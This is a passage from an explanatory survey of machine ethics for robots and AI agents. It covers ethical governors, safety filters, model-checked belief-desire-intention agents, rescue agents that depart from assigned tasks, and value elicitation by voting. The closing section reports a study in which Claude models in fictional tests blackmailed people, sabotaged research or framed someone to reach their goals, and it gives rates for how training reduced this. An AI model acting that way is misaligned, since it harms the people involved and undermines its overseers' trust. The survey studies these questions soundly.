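This gives about 0.08 at the spot itself, 0.5 at 25 cm and 0.92 at 50 cm. If an option left the human's safety at 0.75 or below, that value was its score. Otherwise its score was the robot's own safety, raised if the option obeyed an order and lowered if it disobeyed one. The adjustment was large enough for obedience to outweigh the robot's safety.

| Situation | What the robot did |
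|---|---|
| Its own goal is dangerous, and the human stands still | Went to the safe destination |
| The human orders it to the dangerous destination | Obeyed |
| The human walks towards danger | Blocked the human, then continued to its own goal |
| The human orders it elsewhere, then walks towards danger | Blocked the human, then carried out the order |

These results match the ranking of Asimov's laws, but the formula doesn't guarantee that ranking. An option that disobeys an order but keeps the human safe scores at most 0.25. The robot would prefer an option that obeys the order and leaves the human's safety at 0.5, because that scores 0.5. The First Law overrides the Second only when the danger is severe enough, and the experiments tested only severe danger.

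In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) warn that the mechanisms a robot needs to behave ethically can also be used for unethical purposes.

### Is one step enough?

Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026) object in *Mechanical Conscience* that governors and consequence engines evaluate only individual actions or short plans, while harm can build up over a long course of behaviour.

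The component is limited partly by how far ahead it looks. Winfield and colleagues' rescuer looks ten seconds ahead and can travel at most a metre in that time. If it is further than that from the human's path when the danger first appears in the simulation, it will arrive too late, however good its ethical rule is. Looking further ahead takes much more computing. With 30 actions to choose from, there are 900 sequences of two. Simulating them all for ten seconds per action would mean 9,300 seconds of simulated time, which would take 15.5 seconds to compute, but the robot has only half a second.

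Harms can also accumulate. Suppose a night-care robot wakes a patient briefly to check on them. One check does little harm, so a component that judges each check separately could approve ten in a night.

Batzorig and colleagues propose a filter that changes a proposed action $u_0$ as little as possible while reducing violations of norms:

$$u^*=\arg\min_u\big[(u-u_0)^2+\eta\,\Psi(u)\big]$$

Here $\Psi$ is a weighted sum of the violations and $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a robot proposes to drive at 1 m/s where the limit is 0.6 m/s, and $\Psi$ is the excess speed. With $\eta=0.4$, the filter slows the robot only to 0.8 m/s. It slows the robot to the limit if $\eta$ is at least 0.8.

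This filter also judges one action at a time. To cover a longer course of behaviour, Batzorig and colleagues add up the task reward minus a penalty for violations over a chosen number of future steps. This addresses the objection, but it again requires deciding how much task reward can offset an ethical violation.

A component can deal with accumulation more simply by remembering what has already happened. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate enforcement component wrapped around a care robot that helps people with diabetes to exercise and keep to a diet. The component has nine rules, each with a default and a list of exceptions. For example, when a patient isn't exercising, the robot's default is to wait a minute and show the next exercise. If the patient did too few repetitions, it encourages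 them instead. If it has already encouraged them, it asks on its screen how they are and what they would like. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

The third step needs a record of the second, so this component takes earlier events into account. Because of the order of the exceptions, the robot considers physical problems only after it has encouraged the patient. Under this rule, someone who finishes every repetition in pain would just be shown the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues accept that the robot's main program has to handle severe problems. They tested the component in simulation and on a real robot, and it added negligible computing time.

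*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) describes an architecture in which a moral module first determines which broad types of action are permissible, and a "Guard" then checks whether each basic action fits one of them. The Guard can block the action, request a new decision or propose an alternative. For example, if the only permissible type is "rescue the swimmer", driving away from the river would fail the check even though it harms nobody directly.

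So the objection is strong against a component that checks only the next action, but it doesn't justify removing that component. Vanderelst and Winfield point out that a separate layer is a fail-safe, because it checks behaviour just before the robot carries it out, and that people can examine and verify the layer independently of the controller. A planner that evaluates whole courses of action can still contain a mistake, and a last check may catch it. Dennis lists reasoning over sequences of actions as an open question. For now, it seems best to leave gradual harms to the planner and use the separate component for immediate ones.

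### Checking robots that run on neural networks

A separate check is especially attractive for robots whose movements come straight from a neural network, because there is no explicit plan to inspect. The recent tests mostly concern physical hazards, such as collisions and dropped objects.

*A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to classify a written description of a robot arm's task, and moves the arm to a safe position if the risk score is too high. The model classified about 73% of cases correctly and missed 419 of 1,285 unsafe ones, or about a third. It can't detect a person's hand in the way unless the description mentions it.

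In *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, Bolla (2026) tested a filter much closer to the consequence engine. The filter simulates the network's proposed movement for half a second. If the movement would break a safety rule, for example by knocking something aside or tilting a carried object too far, the filter simulates 15 alternatives and picks the one with the fewest violations. If all of them are unsafe, it also tries lifting the arm out of the way. The robots were simulated, so the filter could use an exact copy of their world.

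The share of safe runs rose by between 11.5 and 30.8 percentage points across eight combinations of network and benchmark. In one combination, it rose from 70.5% to 94.0%, while the share of completed tasks fell from 88% to 83%. The test also shows that a short-sighted filter depends heavily on the actions proposed to it. On two benchmarks, in 43–44% of the cases where the first proposal was unsafe, none of 64 candidates was safe. As *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) states, "Candidate filtering can only improve the actions it receives." For the network that Bolla studied most closely, lifting the arm whenever the first proposal looked unsafe achieved most of the improvement without ranking any alternatives.

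An exact copy of the world is not available outside a simulator. When Bolla added errors with a median of about 3 mm to object positions, the filter lost 70% of its benefit on one benchmark and 34% on another. The filter was also too slow, taking 5 to 8 seconds to check an unsafe proposal when each decision controls only a quarter of a second of movement.

In *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the robot's own network generates a rough picture of what a proposed movement would lead to, instead of running an exact simulation. A small separate network, Safe-Guard, then scores the risk in 32 milliseconds. If the risk is too high, the robot backs away and tries again. In simulation, this reduced hazardous runs from 27.0% to 10.8% without reducing task success. On a real robot arm, it reduced accidents in 60 staged situations from 43 to 6.

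This looks better than Bolla's results for learned predictors, which recognised dangerous situations but were barely better than chance at telling which movement was safe. The training data may explain the difference. Only 1,641 of Bolla's 46,202 training decisions included both safe and unsafe options, while Shan and colleagues deliberately altered good movements to create hazards, including a knife moving towards a person's hand. Safe-Guard's task is also easier, because it only has to accept or reject one movement. In simulation, the robot stops completely after three rejections in a row, which keeps it from hesitating forever but is only safe if nobody needs its help.

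## Agents that reason from beliefs, goals and commitments

A filter can stop a robot, but something else has to decide what the robot does next, which matters most when someone needs its help. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent makes that decision from explicit beliefs and goals. If there are few enough of these, a computer can check every decision the program could make.

### One cycle of the agent

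Programmers usually write a BDI agent as a library of prepared plans. In Gwendolen, a language for such agents, each plan has a trigger, a guard and a body. The trigger is an event, such as gaining a new belief or goal. The guard states what the agent must believe for the plan to apply, and the body lists the steps.

Suppose the cleaning robot sees the child come onto the landing. One pass through its cycle might go like this:

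1. The robot reads its sensors and updates its beliefs. It adds "child near the stairs" and drops "landing clear".
2. The new belief triggers a plan that gives the robot the goal of alerting a parent.
3. The robot looks for plans that serve this goal. One uses the loudspeaker and requires a parent at home, and the other sends a phone message if both parents are out. The robot believes the father is in the kitchen, so only the first applies.
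4. It commits to this plan by adding the steps to its intentions, the things it is in the middle of doing.
5. It carries out the first step, then reads its sensors again before the next one.

A robot that commits to a plan does not have to deliberate again at every step. Winfield and colleagues' rescue robot kept switching between two people, whereas a BDI robot that had set off towards one of them would normally keep going. But it may also persist with a plan that no longer makes sense, so the programmer has to specify which new beliefs should make it stop.

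*Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends giving a system's high-level decisions to a component that reasons from beliefs, goals and commitments, because people can inspect and verify its choices. Conventional control software can still do the steering.

### Ranking plans by their worst violation

A plan library covers only the situations its programmer foresaw. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (2013), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues extended Gwendolen into Ethan, a language for an unmanned aircraft that runs out of prepared plans. They assume the prepared plans are ethical because those plans follow the Rules of the Air, aviation's equivalent of a highway code. Ethan records which plans the aircraft has tried for its current goal. When no untried plans are left, it requests new ones from an external planner, which labels each with the ethical concerns it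 might violate.

Every concern has a rank, and a higher number means a graver violation. Of two plans, the agent prefers the one whose worst violation is less grave. If the worst violations are equally grave, it prefers the plan with fewer violations at that rank. If the plans still tie, it compares them at the next rank down.

In one scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel and can't find a safe landing site. The planner offers three unsafe ones.

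| Landing site | Concerns at risk, with ranks | Worst rank | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field with power lines | Infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) | 4 | 10 |
| Field with people | People (5), low-flying rule (2) | 5 | 7 |
| Empty public road | Infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) | 4 | 6 |

The aircraft lands on the road. The field with power lines has the same worst violation, but landing there also puts objects on the ground at risk. The last column, which Ethan doesn't use, shows why the order of comparison matters. If the road were blocked, Ethan would choose the field with power lines, but an agent that added up the ranks would land among the people, because 7 is less than 10.

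However, the labels record only that a plan risks violating a concern, not how likely or serious the violation would be. A one-in-a-million chance of hitting someone counts the same as near certainty, and a field with one walker in it counts the same as a crowded one. The planners in these tests were also fixed lists of already labelled plans, written separately for each scenario. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, find that test systems throughout the field either gather their evidence in very simple ways or receive it in a convenient form. Working out in flight that a field contains people, and that a particular approach might hit them, could be harder than choosing between the labelled plans.

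### Checking every decision

Model checking checks whether a program ever breaks a stated property. The checker runs the program until the program needs outside information, such as whether another aircraft is still approaching. The checker then supplies one possible answer and lets the program continue. When the run ends or reaches a state the checker has already examined, the checker goes back to the last point with an untried answer and tries it. It stops when it has covered every possibility or found a run that breaks the property.

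Dennis, Fisher and colleagues used a checker called AJPF, which runs the agent's actual program and so avoids the need for a separate model of it. They tested a scenario in which an intruder approaches head-on. The Rules of the Air tell the unmanned aircraft to turn right, but the intruder matches the turn. The planner then offers three plans:

- Turn left, which breaks the turn-right rule (rank 2).
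- Make an emergency landing, which risks breaking the low-flying rule (2), hitting objects on the ground (3) and hitting an aircraft (4).
- Return to base, which risks hitting an aircraft (4).

The checker let the intruder appear or disappear at any point, so each plan might succeed or fail. One of the properties it had to prove was

$$\Box\big(B\,\text{concern}(\varphi_3)\rightarrow B\,\text{others\_violate}(\{\varphi_3,\varphi_4\})\big)$$

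where $\Box$ means "always", $B$ means "the agent believes", $\varphi_3$ is the concern about objects on the ground and $\varphi_4$ is the one about aircraft. In words, if the agent picks a plan that might hit something on the ground, every other untried plan might hit something on the ground or an aircraft. There was one such property for each of the four concerns. Dennis and colleagues proved all four, and each proof searched 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds.

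These four properties don't cover how the agent breaks ties. After a left turn fails, Ethan returns to base, but an agent that made the emergency landing instead would also satisfy all four, because both options risk a violation of the highest rank. The researchers note that further properties of the same kind can establish that the agent always takes the most ethical option.

The journal version, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), states the result as a proof that the agent executes the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". So if the planner mislabels a plan, the agent can choose badly without contradicting the proof. Dennis explains that the search can vary different things. In one version, the checker tried every combination of violated concerns, regardless of what the plans were. In another, the plans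 and their consequences were fixed, but any plan might be unavailable.

Neither version can show that the ranking is right. The 2013 paper contains an unintended example. In its third scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail on the runway, and it can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or continue towards a manned aircraft. The text ranks hitting a manned aircraft as the most serious violation, so the aircraft turns left. But the printed program lists the same four concerns in reverse order, with damage to the unmanned aircraft as the most serious. An agent using that ranking would continue towards the manned aircraft, and a model checker would confirm that it had followed its ranking.

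Checking specific situations can catch such errors. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) distinguish properties that show a program applies its ethical rules correctly from properties that show the rules are the right ones. For the second kind, someone decides in advance what the agent should do in a particular scenario. In a version of the emergency landing that included an empty field, they checked every combination of available sites and confirmed that the aircraft would land on a road only if it couldn't use the field.

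The method is still in use. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) again recommends a BDI agent for high-level decisions, and notes that checking with AJPF happens before deployment and so doesn't slow the robot down. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes related work by Ghosh and Smith, who classify a drone's actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and use model checking to analyse its behaviour as its surroundings change.

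### The probability of a rescue

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, applied the same checker to Winfield's consequence engine, which simulates each possible action and ranks the results. They checked the engine both in a small simulated world and by itself. In the second check, the engine had four abstract actions, each of which could lead to any combination of four outcomes: the human or the robot falling into the hole, and the human or the robot colliding with something. That gives 16 possibilities for each action and 65,536 for all four. They proved that the engine selects an action that lets the human fall only if every other action would also let the human fall.

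The simulated world is a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. The robot can reach any square in one move, and each of two humans has a 50% chance of stepping towards the hole at each time step. The checker could not prove that nobody falls in, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and the person in danger. It did prove that a human in danger never falls in if the robot can reach that person safely.

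To calculate probabilities, they exported the model to PRISM, a checker that also accounts for how likely each step is. PRISM found that the first human never falls and the second falls with probability 0.71875. By contrast, the real robots had saved at least one of two "humans" in only about 58% of runs. Most of this difference comes from the grid. The simulated robot always begins by moving to the far corner, the safe square closest to its goal, and the hole then blocks its way to the second human. The calculated probability is therefore exact for the grid but almost no guide to how the physical robot behaves.

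### Bremner and colleagues' robot

In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019), Bremner, Dennis and colleagues wanted to verify code that runs on a real robot. They combined simulation with BDI reasoning in a separate ethical layer for a NAO humanoid. The main controller proposes tasks, the layer simulates them, and a BDI agent written in Python compares the results. If every proposed task would let the human get too close to danger, the layer adds three of its own, each sending the robot to a point where it could block the human's path. A recorder logs the agent's beliefs, the rules it used and the comparisons it made, so investigators can later reconstruct a decision.

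The agent compares tasks first by how far the human stays from danger, then by whether the task carries out an order, and finally by the robot's own safety. Two tasks that both keep the human beyond a set distance count as equally safe. Unlike Vanderelst and Winfield's earlier scoring formula, this method never lets obedience make up for danger to the human. Inside the set distance, however, even the smallest difference in the human's distance from danger determines the choice, so the robot would ignore an order if doing so kept the human a centimetre further from the hazard.

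The researchers report one demonstration for each of five situations and describe these demonstrations as representative of several trials. In one, a second NAO plays a human who has ordered the robot to go to a dangerous object and is walking towards it too. The robot first cuts the human off. Once the human has stopped, the robot obeys the order and walks to the object.

For the proof, software translated the agent's Python rules into a form that AJPF could check. With two tasks to compare, the search covered 1,192 states, and checking each of three properties based on Asimov's laws took under a minute. With three tasks, the researchers stopped the search after a week. The checker was also trying impossible inputs, such as task 1 being safer than task 2, task 2 safer than task 3, and task 3 safer than task 1. The agent can't pick a best task from such a cycle, so it picks none. After the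 researchers ruled out these cycles, the search covered 1,708,076 states and took between 64 and 76 hours per property.

One extra task multiplied the number of states by more than 1,400. Bremner and colleagues consider three tasks sufficient because the layer adds three proposals, but in their rescue demonstrations the robot compared five, because it also considered the controller's original two. The result probably extends to five tasks, since the agent compares tasks in pairs and the comparisons can't form a circle, but the checker didn't prove this. The proof also depends on a faithful translation from Python, and the researchers recommend building a checker that works on Python directly.

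### Rules that change with the context

The right ranking or set of utilities can change with the situation. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (2021), Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues attach a condition to each situation-dependent part of the agent's ethical information. At each cycle, the agent checks which conditions its beliefs satisfy and updates its utilities or goals before it reasons about what to do.

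In one example, a smart home turns off lights to save energy. Having a light off is worth 1. Poor visibility is worth −10 during the day and evening, but 0 at night, when people are asleep. In the evening, turning off a light would score 1 − 10 = −9, so the home leaves it on. During the day, when people can see without the light, and at night, turning it off scores 1, so the home does so.

Two contexts can apply at once, such as night and a fire. Dennis and colleagues therefore require that contexts which can overlap never assign different values to the same thing. This prevents contradictions, but somebody still has to notice that a fire at night needs its own values. Model checking can help by running the agent through every context to see whether it always protects something important, such as the residents' safety.

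Dennis and Fisher describe how easily such a system can go wrong. They wanted the home to evacuate its residents in a fire, and to turn on the lights first if it was dark. The home applied the doctrine of double effect, which forbids using bad means to a good end, however slight the harm. Having the lights on had a utility of −1 because it uses electricity. Since the residents could leave only if they could see, the lights counted as a bad means to their safety, and the home did not evacuate them.

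Every number in that model looks reasonable, and the residents could easily have approved it. A proof that the home applied double effect correctly would have succeeded, but a check that it always evacuates in a fire would have exposed the problem. The researchers disagreed at first about the remedy, but now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a separate consequence of the lights being on, which would make it a side effect. This is the same difficulty as with the man on the footbridge.

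### Agents that leave their assigned task

So far the agent has chosen how to pursue its goal. In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) ask when it should depart from the goal a user has given it. Their agents drive a rescue vehicle across a 20-by-20 grid. The user names one of five victims to rescue, and the vehicle must reach that victim within 45 time units. It can carry two people and delivers them to a safe place in one corner. Entering a hazard zone, such as a flooded area, breaks a norm.

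All five agents start with the same plan and differ in how they may change it along the way:

- The amoral agent carries out the assigned rescue and ignores everything else.
- The utilitarian agent also makes detours to pick up victims within five squares, if this increases its utility.
- The deontic agent makes no detours, but replaces a step into a hazard zone with a safer one if it can.
- The utilitarian-deontic agent makes detours and avoids hazards.
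- The dutiful agent does the same, but makes a detour only if it can still reach the assigned victim in time.

The dutiful agent's test for picking up an extra victim $v$ in state $s$ is

$$\text{Allowed}(s,v)\;\wedge\;\text{CanStillSucceed}(s,v)\;\wedge\;U(s')>U(s)$$

The first condition requires that $v$ is not in a hazard zone. The second requires that the assigned rescue is still possible after the detour. The third compares the utility $U$ of the present state with that of $s'$, the state in which the vehicle has just picked up $v$. Each person on board adds 50 to $U$, each person delivered adds 100 and each death subtracts 100. Time and exposure to hazards also reduce $U$. The utilitarian-deontic agent uses the same test without the second condition.

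The researchers ran every agent on the same 1,000 random maps, once with a penalty of five time units for each step into a hazard zone and once without. The last two columns show the share of runs in which the agent completed the assigned rescue.

| Agent | Makes detours | Avoids hazards | Protects the assigned rescue | With time penalty | Without time penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | No | 0.726 | 1.000 |
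| Utilitarian | Yes | No | No | Lowest of the five | 0.633 |
| Deontic | No | Yes | No | 0.813 | 0.811 |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | No | Low | 0.507 |
| Dutiful | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.812 | 0.811 |

The deontic agent completes more assigned rescues than the amoral one only when the penalty applies. Without it, the amoral agent does better and always succeeds, because no two squares are more than 38 steps apart. Its failures in the runs with the penalty came from time lost in hazard zones, so the result doesn't show that following norms in itself makes an agent better at its job.

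The dutiful agent and the utilitarian-deontic agent both avoid hazards, so the gap between them has a different source. Without the penalty, the dutiful agent completed 81% of its assigned rescues, while the utilitarian-deontic agent completed 51%. The dutiful agent also rescued more people overall, averaging 1.54 per run compared with 1.36. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues conclude that keeping commitments is a separate part of moral behaviour, whose value doesn't depend on the penalty for hazards.

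The experiment supports part of this. The utilitarian test counts utility only until the vehicle picks up the extra victim. A four-step detour gains 50 points and loses 4, so it passes easily, even if the assigned victim will die ten steps later as a result. An agent that calculated utility to the end of the mission would count that death and might often keep its commitment just to save more people. The dutiful agent benefits from looking further ahead as well as from keeping its commitment, and these runs don't show how much each contributes. The dutiful agent also makes at most one detour per mission, which may explain some of the difference.

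It is more troubling that the deontic and dutiful agents still missed about 19% of their assigned victims when hazards caused no delay. Five randomly placed zones of 16 squares each would cover about 18% of the map, so most of the missed victims were presumably inside a hazard zone. If so, the norm against entering dangerous places keeps a rescue vehicle from reaching the people who most need rescuing.

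The rules for changing plans refer directly to victims, hazard zones and movement, so they work only in this domain. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues say that using the design elsewhere requires writing new rules.

### When should a machine refuse?

None of the instructions in these tests was wrong, since the user always asked for a rescue, and the agents "rebelled" only by helping someone else or avoiding a hazard. Other research covers orders that the machine should not carry out as given. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues cite Mirsky (2025) on "intelligent disobedience", in which an agent tries to achieve what the user really wants while avoiding clearly harmful results, much as a guide dog refuses to lead its owner into traffic.

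Refusal is easiest to justify when the order would seriously harm someone else. Weld and Etzioni's planner already refused any order that it couldn't carry out without breaking a safety constraint. If the danger is only to the person giving the order, the machine has much less reason to interfere. For example, Dennis and Fisher suggest that a support robot might check that a person smoking at home knows the risks, and then leave them alone.

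In an emergency, the machine may only need to postpone carrying out the order. Bremner and colleagues' robot did this when it blocked the human's path and then went where it had been told to go. A delay is easier to defend than a refusal, since the user still gets what they asked for.

A machine should be more reluctant to abandon a harmless task because it has found something better to do. The user may know that another team is already on its way to the second victim, or other rescuers may have stayed away from the first because the robot was going there. The simulation has only one rescuer, so it leaves out much of what makes commitments valuable. But commitments shouldn't be absolute, because the dutiful agent would drive past any number of people if stopping for them meant missing the one it was sent to save.

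In most such cases, the robot should ask. If it can't get an answer in time, it should at least report that it is leaving its task, so that someone else can take over. None of the five agents' rules includes such a message.

A designer could also write the conditions for leaving a task as a property and give it to a model checker. The property might allow the agent to abandon its assigned victim only if it believes it can no longer reach that person in time. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues tested their agents only in simulation, and a thousand random maps can easily miss a rare situation in which an agent abandons someone it could have saved. A model checker searches exhaustively, so it would find that situation if the model includes it and is small enough to search.

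## Where the rules and values come from, and how the result is tested

A model checker can prove that a rescue vehicle never leaves its assigned victim without a permitted reason, but somebody has to decide which reasons to permit. Somebody also has to supply a planner's utilities and a logic's premises. Researchers have asked ethicists and the public for this moral content, and some now use a language model to write the first draft.

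### Learning a principle from ethicists' verdicts

Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, start from the belief that ethicists agree about the right action in many particular cases. Their program combines Ross's duties with machine learning. It takes an ethicist through such cases and works out a general principle that fits all the ethicist's verdicts.

Each case compares two actions. The ethicist names the morally relevant features, and each feature becomes a duty to maximise or minimise that feature. Each action gets a whole number for each duty, positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates the duty. For each duty, the program subtracts the worse action's number from the better action's number.

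One of their examples is a car that can take control from its driver. In two of the cases, the options differ only in how well they keep the car in its lane and how far they respect the driver's autonomy. In the first, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object. In the second, the driver keeps drifting out of the lane for no visible reason.

| Case | Take control (lane, autonomy) | Leave the driver alone (lane, autonomy) | Better action | Difference |
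|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding an object | −1, −1 | −1, 1 | Leave the driver alone | 0, 2 |
| Drifting | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | Take control | 2, −2 |

Reversing the signs gives two examples of wrong verdicts, (0, −2) and (−2, 2). GenEth uses inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that searches for a logical rule covering all the right verdicts and none of the wrong ones. It starts with a rule that accepts everything and raises the minimum difference required on each duty until the rule excludes the wrong verdicts. After the first case, it is enough to require a difference of at least −1 on autonomy. This would reject the correct verdict in the second case, so the program also adds a separate clause. With $\Delta_L$ for the difference on lane-keeping and $\Delta_A$ for autonomy, the result is

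$$(\Delta_L\ge-1\ \wedge\ \Delta_A\ge-1)\ \vee\ \Delta_L\ge1$$

An action counts as preferable if it scores at most one point lower than the alternative on each duty, or if it scores higher on lane-keeping. The first case meets the first condition, the second case meets the second, and the wrong verdicts meet neither.

If two cases have identical numbers but opposite verdicts, the program reports a contradiction, and the ethicist has to add a feature or use a finer scale. After six driving cases, the principle covered five duties in five clauses. A user can trace any decision to a clause and then to the cases behind it.

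Anderson and Anderson use clauses because they had proved in earlier work that fixed weights can't capture every relationship between duties. Fixed weights are enough for their six driving cases, though. Giving lane-keeping and preventing harm a weight of 2 each, and the other three duties a weight of 1 each, produces the right verdict in all six.

GenEth starts from a rule that accepts everything, so the finished principle still accepts whatever the cases didn't exclude. Suppose one option keeps the car in its lane but injures a pedestrian, and the other leaves the lane and spares the pedestrian. The first satisfies the clause about lanes and the second satisfies the clause about harm, so the principle ranks each above the other and treats them as tied. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases don't cover every interaction between duties, and they expect more cases to refine the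 principle.

They also want to use the principle to sort actions from best to worst, but this can go wrong. If three actions differ only in respect for autonomy, with scores of −1, 0 and 1, the third beats the first, but the middle one ties with both because the rule treats a one-point difference as a tie. A program could therefore choose the middle action, depending on the order in which it compares them.

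To test GenEth, Anderson and Anderson gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about driving, search and rescue, medication reminders, and whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment. The ethicists agreed with the system on 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. However, GenEth had been trained on 60% of the cases in the questions, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. The other four agreed on 95 of 112 answers, or 85%.

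The system gave the majority's answer to every question, so no other set of answers could have scored higher. The remaining 12% comes entirely from disagreement among the ethicists. At least one of them dissented on 11 of the 28 questions, and two ethicists picked at random would have given the same answer at most 80% of the time. Anderson and Anderson say that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree, but they treat a majority as a consensus. If a single dissenter counts as genuine disagreement, their rule would exclude more than a third of their own test questions.

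### Putting the question to the public

The Moral Machine website showed visitors a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and asked which of two groups it should sacrifice. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, turned about 18 million of these answers, from 1.3 million people, into a voting system. A car would use the system only if it couldn't technically avoid the dilemma and the law didn't settle what to do.

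The system describes each outcome $x$ with 23 numbers, such as how many children or dogs would die and whether the victims were crossing legally. It then learns a list of weights $\beta_i$ for each voter $i$. The probability that the voter prefers outcome $x$ to outcome $z$ is

$$P(x\succ_i z)=\Phi\big(\beta_i\cdot(x-z)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ turns a difference in score into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50% and a difference of 1 gives 84%. The last step before deployment is to average the weights of all the voters. In an emergency, the car only has to score each outcome with the averaged weights and choose the highest. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that many common voting rules would accept this choice if the averaged model described the voters correctly, so the designer doesn't have to pick one of those rules.

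The averaged model chose the same outcome as a vote among the individual models in 98.2% of tests with two options and 95.1% with ten. These figures measure only what averaging loses, not whether the individual models are right, and each of those was based on only about 14 answers from one voter. In a simulation with invented voters, the method found the right winner 84.3% of the time with 30 answers per voter and 92.4% with 100.

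Averaging voters' preferences can produce a different winner from counting their votes. Suppose two voters favour option A by 1 point and a third favours option B by 3. The first two would each choose A 84% of the time and the third almost never would, so A gets about 56% of the expected vote. But the average difference is (1 + 1 − 3)/3, or −1/3, so the averaged model chooses B. In this model, a 3-point preference means that the voter answers very consistently, which doesn't show that more is at stake. Noothigattu and colleagues make a similar criticism of a system for allocating kidneys: if people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, it doesn't follow that treating the young patient is worth nine times as much.

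Averaging can also leave a minority with no influence. If 80% of voters would always spare pedestrians and 20% would always spare passengers, and both groups feel equally strongly, the car spares pedestrians every time. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) criticises this averaging and finds that its problems can remain even when opinions also vary within each group.

Even with a better voting method, designers would still need a reason to let popular opinion decide. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects that popular preferences can contain bias, which designers would then build into their cars, and that matching those preferences doesn't make a machine moral. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, adds that researchers who use such surveys often treat facts about what people think as facts about what is right. Someone who believes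 there are no objective moral facts might reply that social acceptance is the best available standard. LaCroix accepts this but says it doesn't answer the objection, because researchers should then say that they are measuring acceptance.

Noothigattu and colleagues defend their approach by arguing that philosophers have debated the true principles for centuries, while a car needs an answer now. They also expect much of the noise from careless answers to cancel out. That is plausible for random mistakes, but not for a prejudice that most voters share. They acknowledge that using a victim's gender or profession is contentious, and that the data contain no probabilities or degrees of harm.

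Voting seems easier to justify as a fair procedure than as a way of finding the truth. Some of the same researchers applied the method to a Pittsburgh charity that distributes surplus food, with a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees as the voters. These people knew the work, and they had a much stronger claim to take part in the decision than a website's users have to decide which pedestrian a car should hit. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted their choices about 90% of the time.

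### Rules drafted by a language model

People who agree on a broad principle such as beneficence still have to work out what it requires in each situation. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a car taking an unauthorised shortcut, which may be justified if a passenger urgently needs a doctor, but not on a leisure trip. Writing rules for every such situation takes a lot of work. Their prototype Principles2Plan, presented in December 2025, is meant to reduce this work by having a language model draft the rules that become the planner's action costs.

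The user uploads a planning problem, states any assumptions and names the principles that matter. The language model suggests rules and explains why it suggested each one, and the user can add, delete or change rules before rating their ethical features. The model then translates the rules into code, and the user checks the code against the plain-language rules before the planner runs.

Zhong and colleagues had evaluated the underlying method with one language model, a version of DeepSeek-R1. The generated rules scored an average of 0.82 on a measure of similarity in meaning between sentences, and code generation succeeded 82.2% of the time. They describe these results as promising but not exceptional. Neither number measures whether the rules were morally sound, because a rule can closely resemble a good one but omit an important exception, and code can run perfectly but express the wrong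 rule.

Zhong and colleagues report no user study of Principles2Plan, so it is unclear whether people notice bad rules, or whether reviewing a draft is quicker than writing the rules themselves. Reviewers may find it easier to correct a rule on the screen than to notice that one is missing. They also need to understand planning code, and Zhong and colleagues concede that many of the intended users won't.

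### Conduct that comes from training

The conduct of widely used language models comes mainly from training, and they don't normally run a planner with explicit moral costs when they answer a question. Anthropic, for example, has written a "constitution" for its model Claude, which Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, describe as a 20,000-word account of Claude's values, character and ethical framework that plays a direct role in training. The effect of a sentence in the constitution depends on what the model has learned from it and whether that carries over to new situations, whereas a clause in GenEth determines particular decisions.

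In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this with older Claude models. In their fictional test scenarios, a model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 took such actions after different kinds of extra training. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Extra training | Amount, in tokens | Misconduct in the tests |
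|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More examples with such reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising people on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Examples of good behaviour alone helped little, even though they closely resembled the test. The advice examples worked far better for their size, although the AI only discussed a dilemma that a person faced. Their quality mattered a great deal, and misconduct rose to 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution.

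Training on scenarios like the test reduced misconduct on the test but not in separate automated audits, so a good score no longer meant that the model behaved well elsewhere. The model trained on advice did best in the audits overall. Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the documents looked nothing like the tests.

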